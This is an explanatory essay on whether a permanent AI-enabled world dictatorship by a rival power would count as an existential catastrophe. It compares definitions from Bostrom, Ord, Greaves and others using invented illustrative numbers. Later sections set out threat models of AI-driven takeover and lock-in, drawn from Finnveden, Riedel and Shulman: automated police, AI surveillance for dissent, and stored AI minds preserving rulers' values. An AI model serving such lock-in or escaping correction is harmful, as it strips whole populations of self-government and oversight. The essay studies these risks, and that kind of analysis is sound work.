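# Could a dystopian AI future under a rival power count as an existential catastrophe, whatever its probability?

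## The scenario and the terms needed to judge it

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or destroys most of the value its long-term future could have had. Human extinction is the standard example. Philosophers who study the far future also apply the term to some worlds in which people survive, though they disagree about which ones. That disagreement now matters in practice, because prominent people in the AI industry warn that a hostile or authoritarian state could use advanced AI to take lasting control of the world. It is not obvious that human survival under such a regime would belong in the same category as extinction, or that the answer should depend on how likely the regime is.

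A rival power in such warnings is a state, or its ruling group, that the speaker's own country competes with. In the current debate, the speaker's country is usually the United States and the rival is China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The label depends on the speaker's country. Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, has warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political and institutional security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

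### From a lead in AI to control of the world

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, described the scenario in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph he self-published in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has described it in several essays. Their accounts differ in tone but describe much the same mechanism.

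The scenario begins when one state obtains huge numbers of AI systems that can do the work of scientists, engineers and military planners, while other states have nothing comparable. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines 100 million of these artificial geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He thinks a country three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The lead may also grow, since each generation of AI can help design the next. Amodei makes this point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and worries that nobody would catch up with whoever got there first.

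The state then turns its lead into power over other states. Aschenbrenner's model for this is the Gulf War of 1991, which he discusses in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his monograph. By his figures, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so he expects a lead of one to three years to be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough even to find and disable a nuclear arsenal. Amodei is less sure, and doubts only that the nuclear deterrent is safe to rely on. He adds that a state might take over others by surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response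 would make sense.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner takes it to be. The coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. Controlling the world would require ruling populations as well as defeating armies.

Both writers think AI would most change how rulers keep control at home. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who may refuse an order or join a revolt. Amodei thinks this dependence limits how repressive present autocracies can be, and automated enforcement would remove that limit. Aschenbrenner pictures millions of robotic police that obey a single leader, AI systems that check each citizen for dissent, and lie detection that hardly ever fails, which together would end coups and uprisings. The result would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer displace a set of rulers, institutions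 or values. Combined with military superiority abroad, this kind of rule at home would lead to what Amodei calls "a global totalitarian dictatorship".

In the regime under judgement, a rival power controls the world through advanced AI, and most people survive and live under its rule. Several similar scenarios are easy to confuse with it. A rival might become the richest country and sell its technology and political model to everyone else. It might use AI to make its rule unbreakable at home and leave foreigners alone. Or the world might split into several autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a possibility Amodei also fears. Each of these could be very bad, and some may be more likely than the regime, but no single power rules the world in any of them.

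### The warnings and the replies

Both men describe the stakes in terms of survival. Aschenbrenner writes that in the race to build human-level AI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes of an "existential imperative" to stop the CCP from taking the lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a blunter line from the same essay, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

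In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also called for slower progress in AI capabilities and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while still holding that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. His latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), rejects a halt to AI development, and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic takes the same position in a policy paper on how American and Chinese AI might compare in 2028, though it also claims that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power.

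Critics have mostly disputed how likely this scenario is. The Korea Times reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the September essay by calling such talk "fearmongering". Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. This is a fair challenge, and the example of the Gulf War doesn't resolve it. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence.

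### Three meanings of "existential"

These warnings depend heavily on the word "existential," which has at least three meanings. It can refer to the survival of a state, of the human species, or of humanity's long-term potential, which is what humanity and its descendants could still achieve over the whole future.

In ordinary political usage, "existential" refers to a nation's survival. Amodei uses the word this way when he writes that a state has a "legitimate, often existential, interest" in protecting its population. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland's territory in 1795, and no independent Polish state returned until 1918. The partition was existential for Poland as a state, but it never endangered the human species and seems not to have damaged humanity's long-term potential.

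A different part of *The Adolescence of Technology* concerns human survival. Amodei discusses "mirror life", hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so existing organisms might be unable to digest them. In the worst case, he writes, they could spread until they destroyed all life on Earth. That would eliminate every state and destroy all of humanity's potential.

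Humanity could lose its long-term potential even if it survived and every great power remained intact. In the several-bloc world, each power could keep its territory and independence, and nobody need die as a result of the arrangement. But if every bloc locked in a miserable form of rule, most of what the future might have held could be lost.

An American official who says "Losing the AI race is existential" with this regime in mind could mean three things. If the official means national survival, the claim is true almost by definition, because a country under a rival's rule no longer governs itself. If the official means species survival, the claim is false, since the population in the scenario survives. A reckless race might raise the chance of extinction, but that is a reason to worry about racing, whoever wins. If the official means long-term potential, the claim could be true or false,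 depending on how long the regime would last and how much of the future's value it would destroy. Knowing the military balance would not be enough to settle this.

It is a mistake to argue for the national claim and then draw conclusions that only the claim about long-term potential could support. People who give existential catastrophes priority over nearly everything else do so because almost the whole future is at stake. The loss of a state, however terrible, does not by itself put that much at stake. In Aschenbrenner's chapter, the different meanings appear close together. Its opening lines are about the survival of the "free world", a group of political systems. Some pages later, Aschenbrenner says the greatest "existential risk" from AI is new means of mass death. His passage on rulers whom nobody could remove comes nearest to long-term potential, but it does not use the word "existential".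 A reader who applies the word from one passage to another will think Aschenbrenner has argued for more than he has.

Sometimes "existential" has none of these meanings and is used only for emphasis, and it would be a mistake to base a theory on such uses. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Amodei wrote that this made export controls on AI chips "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". ChinaTalk quoted the line at the top of an interview with him.

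### Catastrophe, risk and probability

A catastrophe is an event, and a risk is the chance that it happens. Writers on the subject often use "existential risk" for both, which makes it hard to tell whether they are judging how bad something would be or how likely it is.

How bad an event would be doesn't depend on how likely it is. If a fire burns a house to the ground, it is the same disaster for the owner whether the wiring was sound and the chance of a fire that year was 1%, or the wiring was rotten and the chance was 50%. Replacing rotten wiring makes such a fire less likely, but doesn't reduce the damage it would do.

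"If this house burned down, it would be a disaster" is a conditional judgement, about what would be true if the event happened. "This house is a serious worry" is an unconditional judgement, because it also takes into account how likely the event is. Much of the public argument over the regime is about the unconditional judgement, including Bauschard's doubts and a remark in Amodei's latest essay. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He may well be right, but that doesn't settle how bad the disaster would be.

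Probabilities can be conditional too. Imagine a town of 1,000 houses. In one year 10 of them catch fire, and 4 of those 10 burn to the ground. The probability that a house burns to the ground is then 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. The probability that it burns to the ground *given that it catches fire* is 4 in 10, or 40%. In symbols:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

where A is "burns to the ground", B is "catches fire", and the bar stands for "given". With the town's figures, 0.4% divided by 1% gives 40%. If a careless winter doubles the fires to 20 and the total losses to 8, the unconditional probability doubles to 0.8% while the conditional one stays at 40%.

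The same arithmetic applies to the disputes about the regime. The chance that a rival comes to rule the world through an AI lead is the chance that it gains a decisive lead, multiplied by the chance that it wins control given that lead. Bauschard's question about how a lead becomes domination and Aschenbrenner's uncertainty about the CCP's intentions both bear mostly on the second factor. The chance that the regime would endure once established is a separate number, which could be high even if the regime is very unlikely ever to arise.

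Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an uninsured house is worth $300,000 and a fire would leave nothing of value. If the chance of a fire this year is 1%, the house's expected value is 0.99 × $300,000 + 0.01 × $0, or $297,000. If the chance is 50%, it is $150,000. In either case, the house will actually be worth $300,000 or nothing at the end of the year. Expected value is therefore the right tool for deciding how much to spend on new wiring, but an odd one for describing how bad a fire would be. Some definitions of existential catastrophe nevertheless rely on expected value, and under those definitions the probability of the regime can affect whether it counts as one.

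### An invented scale

Comparing the regime with extinction requires a scale of value. This report assigns extinction a value of 0, the future under the regime a value of 6, and the future without the regime an expected value of 60. These numbers are invented for illustration, and only their proportions matter.

The 60 is an average that allows for other disasters. For example, it could represent a 75% chance of a future worth 80 and a 25% chance of extinction. A world that escapes the regime is therefore not safe on this scale, though its prospects are much better.

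The figure of 6 is based on the assumption that the regime lasts, and that life under it is worth something but falls far short of what people could otherwise have had. On these figures, the regime removes 54 of the 60 points of expected value, or nine tenths, while extinction removes all 60. The 6 should be higher for someone who expects the regime to crumble within a century, or who thinks that a rich and stable autocracy would preserve much of what matters. It should be lower, perhaps below 0, for someone who expects suffering on a vast scale. None of the three figures includes the chance that the regime comes about.

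## Which definitions include a world that survives but is dystopian

On the invented scale, the regime removes nine tenths of the future's expected value, yet most people live through it. Whether that makes it an existential catastrophe depends on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several. Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys most of them in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She assumes that a permanent world dictatorship with miserable subjects should count, and treats it as a flaw if a definition excludes that case. Her survey is therefore a good guide to what each definition covers, but not an independent argument that the regime should count.

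### Extinction only

The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe covers only extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) states it as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Greaves refines this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She adds "premature" because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. She avoids "the human species" because our descendants evolving into a different species would not in itself be a disaster.

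If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, a dystopian regime under a rival power doesn't qualify, because its subjects survive. This definition is easy to understand and apply, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it fails a test case they call Example A. In it, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, so nobody has a chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that most of the damage came with the takeover, after which it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

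The takeover did most of the harm, whether or not a free civilisation would have survived the same eruption. If a free civilisation would have died too, the millennia before the eruption were all the future humanity was going to have, and the regime spoiled them. If it would have survived, the regime also deprived humanity of everything that would have come afterwards.

Another of Greaves's reasons for looking beyond extinction is that people disagree about how bad it would be. Some moral views give little weight to future people never being born, and some people think other animals would be better off without us. Someone who holds either view may still regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe of the largest kind.

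### Bostrom's crunches and shrieks

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced a concept wider than extinction. He sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable disaster, while a terminal one kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal. His terminal disasters include a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people, so a global disaster can be existential even if humanity survives it. He treats probability as a separate dimension that affects how serious a risk is but not how it is classified.

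He formally defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divides the outcomes into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

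The regime could be what Bostrom calls a crunch or a shriek. His crunches include a misguided world government that uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from insurrection and then stops progress for good, much as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. His shrieks include a stable, intolerant world government that allows only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. He says a small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, which is close to what Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear. A rival that won through AI would probably keep developing technology, so "shriek" seems the better fit.

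Whether a dystopia counts depends heavily on how long the regime lasts. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and puts suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom's paper partly answers this by saying that an endurable risk need not be acceptable or minor, and that such a Reich could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. Also, a term that covered every great horror would not distinguish those from which humanity would never recover.

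Bostrom revised the definition in 2013. As Cotton-Barratt and Ord quote it, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because the definition specifies "desirable" development, a rival's victory could still count even if the rival advanced every science and settled other planets, provided the civilisation it spread was hardly worth having. Under this definition, the catastrophe in Example A happens at the takeover, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord want.

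### Ord's dystopias

Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation remains but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with Fitch, he described the harshest form of this dystopia, "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves people into extremely constrained lives.

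Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as an EA Forum article explains. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The article's example, from the writer Scott Alexander, is a society in which everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks and must join in killing anybody who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. A desired dystopia is one that most people want. Ord's examples, quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognises some key form of injustice.

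The regime would begin as an enforced dystopia, but it could become a desired one if its schools and propaganda led most of its subjects to want it after a few generations, even though their lives had not improved. It could also become an undesired dystopia if the officials who ran it came to hate it but were each too afraid of the automated police to say so. On Ord's definition, it could remain an existential catastrophe through either change, so popular support would not settle whether it was one.

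The definition also doesn't require misery. Ord writes that if humanity's potential is far greater than what it has achieved so far, permanently locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child may be content, but loses most of what life could have offered. A regime under which people live comfortably could therefore qualify. Another post for Convergence Analysis points out that Ord also includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people create. If the future contained digital minds of that kind, what they could achieve would also affect whether that future counted as an existential catastrophe.

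### A slight chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B is harder to classify. A totalitarian regime controls the Earth, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something people should try to avoid for the same reasons. But if it is one and humanity later recovers, the loss of potential was not permanent. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle the question. Ord's book is clearer because it includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery".

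In a case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", the regime's structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. She thinks this chance is too small to stop the regime from counting as an existential catastrophe. That seems right, but it is a serious problem for definitions that use the word "potential".

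Suppose humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. On the invented scale, the best possible future before the takeover was worth 80. After the takeover, that value is still possible, because rebels might win and everything might then go well. Humanity's potential has therefore not fallen, even though there is a 99% chance that nobody will enjoy such a future. Under this definition, a regime destroys nearly all of humanity's potential if escape is impossible, but none of it if there is a 1% chance of escape.

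Greaves adds that, strictly speaking, almost nothing becomes impossible. A quantum fluctuation could restore humanity after extinction, and if possibilities like that count, even extinction leaves humanity's potential intact. Counting only realistic possibilities would avoid this result, but a possibility is realistic when its probability is large enough. It would be strange to use probabilities to decide which possibilities count and then ignore them when comparing a 1% chance of escape with a 60% chance.

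Ord considers another reading, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, since many of the catastrophes people worry about would be catastrophic precisely because humanity will not act well. The regime's rulers, for example, are part of humanity, and the best thing they could do is give up power, so this reading assumes that the regime would end immediately.

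Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, so a definition based on potential is equivalent to one that mentions expected value directly. On the invented scale, a 1% chance of getting back to 60 raises the value of the future under the regime only from 6 to about 6.5, so almost all of the loss remains.

### How things turn out and how they look at the time

The remaining definitions differ over when to measure the loss. A judgement is ex post if it depends on how things turn out, and ex ante if it depends on the prospects at the time. If a man drives home drunk and hits nobody, his journey did no damage ex post but was still bad ex ante, because he risked killing someone.

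On the ex post definition that Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. People who lived through the takeover could never be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might fall sooner than anyone expected. If there were only a slim chance of escape, they could put the probability that it was one at about 99%. That would still be an excellent reason to prevent it, and Greaves notes that making such a takeover less likely would generally reduce existential risk on this definition too.

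The ex post definition has odd results. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The delay changes which people are later conceived, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Your help caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it seems to have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to the same disaster.

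Counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, would avoid this result but would also exclude the regime. The takeover might last a week and kill few people, with nearly all of the loss coming in the centuries that followed. Most of the loss from extinction also lies outside the event, in the future that never happens. A definition could instead require the loss to be a predictable result of the event, but Greaves suggests that an ex ante definition may then be more natural.

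Cotton-Barratt and Ord count any event that removes a large fraction of the future's expected value as an existential catastrophe. The takeover in Example B clearly qualifies, because it removes most of that value whether or not humanity later escapes. They have objective probabilities in mind, while Greaves prefers the probabilities that the available evidence supports. The difference matters if only the rulers know that nobody can remove them.

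Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, and has them all tortured throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life then returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves would exclude this case because realistic existential catastrophes lower expected welfare across humanity's whole future, and she wants to focus attention on those. She does not claim that the sadist's crime would be any less bad. Under her condition, a regime that tortured vast numbers of digital minds and collapsed after fifty years would not count, but one with a 1% chance of escape still would.

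### If the regime later falls

If the regime fell after a century and humanity recovered completely, it would not, in hindsight, have been an existential catastrophe, even if it had ruined billions of lives. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. A century is one ten-thousandth of that, so nearly all of humanity's future would remain.

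On the ex ante definition, the takeover was an existential catastrophe even though the regime later fell, because most of the expected value disappeared when the rival took control. The regime's fall was a separate event that restored that value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, meaning one that leaves much more expected value after it than there was before. They think the origin of life may have been one, since it may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future.

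Greaves likes this description because it reflects both that the takeover was, on the evidence at the time, worth almost any sacrifice to avoid and that its effects turned out to be far less bad than expected. The ex post definition can accommodate both facts, but only by saying that the takeover was very probably an existential catastrophe and then withdrawing the label when the regime fell. The ex ante definition is more convenient for people who have to decide what to do before or during the takeover. A historian writing ten thousand years later might reasonably prefer the ex post definition, since it would be odd to say that a century of tyranny had destroyed the future she was living in.

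The chance of escape might instead disappear. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that humanity would then have suffered two existential catastrophes, because it lost most of its expected value when it entered the regime and most of what remained when the chance of escape vanished. The second loss is that large only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If it is worth 6, and a 1% chance of escape raises that to about 6.5, then losing that chance removes only about a twelfth of the remaining value, which would be terrible but not a second existential catastrophe.

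### The dispute over the word

Some people object that "existential" should mean that something ceases to exist. Greaves has some sympathy with this, but replies that it would be a reason to rename the wider category, which would still need a definition. She keeps the word for continuity with existing discussions. She also suggests that a flourishing future for humanity does cease to exist in these cases. This reply is weaker, because almost any disappointment ends some future that people had hoped for.

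The term "existential catastrophe" does cause confusion. Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain in *Democratising Risk* that the media repeatedly report Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means. It would similarly make sense to say "permanent world dictatorship" when that is the fear. People could then disagree about whether such a regime counts as an existential catastrophe without disagreeing about how bad it would be.

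### Hidden moral assumptions

Cremer and Kemp also object, more fundamentally, that nobody can say how much of the future's value an event destroys without some view about what is valuable. They think the field has mostly relied on a "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines transhumanism (valuing the exploration of forms of life beyond the human), total utilitarianism (aiming at the greatest possible sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (often giving priority to the effects of our choices on the far future). They argue that few people hold all three views. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

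Cremer and Kemp find these assumptions most visible in Bostrom's work. On his later account, humanity fails if it never reaches a stable state of "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. They point out that a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

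Ord tries to avoid this by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a minimum, then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. Anyone who calls a future dystopian has already made a moral judgement. Cremer and Kemp think neutral wording can make matters worse, because hidden assumptions are harder for readers to challenge. They would prefer researchers to study the causes and probability of extinction and other global catastrophes separately from the ethics of different kinds of society.

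Cremer and Kemp are right that the wider definitions depend on moral views, but this weakens the case against the regime less than one might expect. They suggest that researchers could start by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. A world of constant surveillance and fear, with no way out, is a strong candidate, and people can object to it without being transhumanists. Greaves observes that even people who don't think extinction would be very bad are likely to count a totalitarian takeover of this kind as an existential catastrophe.

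The objection is much stronger against a mild regime. According to the EA Forum article, classical utilitarians might have to call a world dystopian even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because far happier worlds may be attainable. On that view, a rival that gave everyone such a life forever would have caused an existential catastrophe. Most people would find this verdict bizarre, and anyone who endorses it should admit that it comes from a particular moral theory.

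### How much is "a large fraction"?

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too vague for rigorous risk assessment. They ask how severe the destruction must be and how likely it must be to be permanent. Ord leaves his thresholds vague on purpose, though he says very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" of potential into Ord's definition and use a different term for smaller permanent losses. Greaves suggests 90% as a possible threshold but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks the vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

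Whether the regime qualifies depends on the threshold. It loses 54 points out of 60, which is exactly 90%, and Greaves's formula requires the loss to be greater than the threshold. The regime therefore qualifies easily at a threshold of 50% but narrowly fails at 90%. A milder regime worth 20 would reduce humanity's expected value by two thirds, so it would also qualify only at 50%. If the regime were worth less than 0, it would qualify at either threshold.

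The expected-value definition does at least answer Cremer and Kemp's two questions with one number. Suppose the threshold is a 50% loss, and the regime has a 40% chance of falling soon enough for humanity to get back to 60. The future after the takeover is then worth 27.6, a loss of 54%, so the regime still counts. The definition sets no separate minimum for permanence, but a milder regime would need to be more secure to qualify.

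Nothing in ethics makes 50% the correct threshold, and it would be silly to treat a loss of 49% as a different kind of event from a loss of 51%. People who use the term "existential catastrophe" should say which threshold they mean, especially when discussing a regime that is unpleasant but not hellish.

The verdicts below are for a regime worth 6 on the invented scale, with a threshold of 50% where the definition needs one.

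| Definition | Nobody can escape | About a 1% chance of escape | The regime soon falls and humanity recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Not an existential catastrophe | Not one | Not one |
| Permanent and drastic destruction of potential (Bostrom) | Existential catastrophe | Unclear | Not one, because the loss was not permanent |
| Destruction of long-term potential (Ord) | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe if recovery had been only a remote chance |
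| Loss of the best future still possible | Existential catastrophe only if escape is strictly impossible | Not one | Not one |
| Loss of most realised value (ex post) | Existential catastrophe | Very probably one | Not one |
| Loss of most expected value (ex ante; Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe, then a eucatastrophe |

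## Whether the regime could last long enough

The regime would have to last extraordinarily long to count as an existential catastrophe on most definitions that include more than extinction, because a century of tyranny would spoil very little of a million-year future. People often use "lock-in" for much shorter periods. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the word to features of the world that become stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A regime that lasted five centuries would meet that definition but take up only 0.05% of a million years.

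### How small the chance of collapse must be

If the regime had a 1% chance of collapsing in each century, it would last 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as recorded history. Its chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving a million years would be 0.99 to the power of 10,000, a number with 43 zeros after the decimal point.

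Now suppose that humanity has a million years ahead of it, that every century matters equally, and that people recover fully as soon as the regime falls. The regime would then occupy about 1% of the future on average and destroy nine tenths of the value of that 1%. On the invented scale, the future would be worth about 59.5 instead of 60. So a regime could outlast every government in history and still not come close to being an existential catastrophe. (In Greaves's case of the narrow escape hatch, by contrast, 1% is the chance of escape over the regime's whole life.)

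The same assumptions give the following results for more secure regimes.

| Chance of collapse per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically none | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | About 1 in 22,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 86% |

To remove half of the future's expected value, the regime's chance of collapse would have to be below about 1 in 7,600 per century. If humanity could have had ten million years, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 76,000. The longer humanity's future could have been, the more secure the regime would have to be.

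A constant chance of collapse is probably unrealistic, though. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers could achieve "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. If a regime has a 10% chance of collapse in its first century, and that chance halves every century after, its chance of ever collapsing is only about 19%. In its first century it is ten times as likely to collapse as the regime with a constant 1% chance, yet it would probably last as long as humanity could.

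A regime can also do permanent damage without lasting, if what follows it is no better. Suppose only one collapse in a hundred led to recovery, and the other ninety-nine put similar rulers in power. If the chance of collapse were 1% per century, the chance of recovery would be 1 in 10,000 per century, and the loss would be 57%.

Nobody knows the true rate, and averaging the possible rates would understate the expected loss. Suppose there is a 60% chance that collapse is practically impossible and a 40% chance that its probability is 1% per century. The future is worth 6 out of 60 in the first case and 59.5 in the second, so its expected value is about 27, a loss of 54%. Using the average rate of 0.4% per century would instead give a loss of about 2%. The verdict therefore depends much more on whether AI could make collapse nearly impossible than on how long dictatorships usually last.

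### Why earlier regimes fell

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed argument that the regime could last long enough. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper begins with the reasons governments have failed to last, which it groups into foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and revolt.

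Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it, as the economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian state survives only if it finds successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the state must either expose those successors to the outside world, where they may stop believing, or fall dangerously behind.

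A world government would remove this dilemma. Its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate, because there would be no richer neighbour to envy and no rival to fall behind. Caplan, quoted in Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, thinks stagnation could even help the regime last, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only dangerous changes.

Caplan's account of the Soviet collapse is too simple. In a later Econlib post (2010), he blames leaders like Gorbachev who "weren't evil enough to retain power", but he leaves out the failing economy and the nationalist movements in the republics. North Korea fits his dilemma fairly well, even though the Kim family's two successions with a much richer South next door are some evidence against him, because the family kept power by isolating the country and accepting poverty.

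He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his argument depends on there being no countries outside the regime. His minimum of a thousand years is also only 0.1% of a million years, so a regime could last long enough to meet it without being an existential catastrophe.

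The evidence is mixed on whether ending ageing would make dictatorships last much longer. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most lose power for other reasons. A ruler who didn't age would still need protection against coups, wars and revolts, though Stalin and Mao both died in office and might otherwise have ruled for much longer.

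New technology can undermine a regime by changing which values spread. Farming favoured larger and more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. In some revolts, soldiers or police turn against the government or stand aside, and in the rest, the rebels win even though the government's supporters keep fighting.

### How AI could hold a regime in place

A world regime would face no foreign states, so AI would mainly have to deal with the other threats to the regime's survival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how AI could preserve a set of values, pursue them, and prevent anyone or anything from interfering.

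Digital storage makes the values themselves easy to preserve. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a particular point before the next check, and the errors are independent. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it will be wrong at that point about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 million. An earthquake or a meteor could damage every copy in one place, so the regime would keep others around the world and replace any it lost.

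Even a perfectly preserved text can be unclear, because its writers could not foresee every dilemma. The regime could instead store an AI mind that had learned in great detail what the founders wanted, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution meant.

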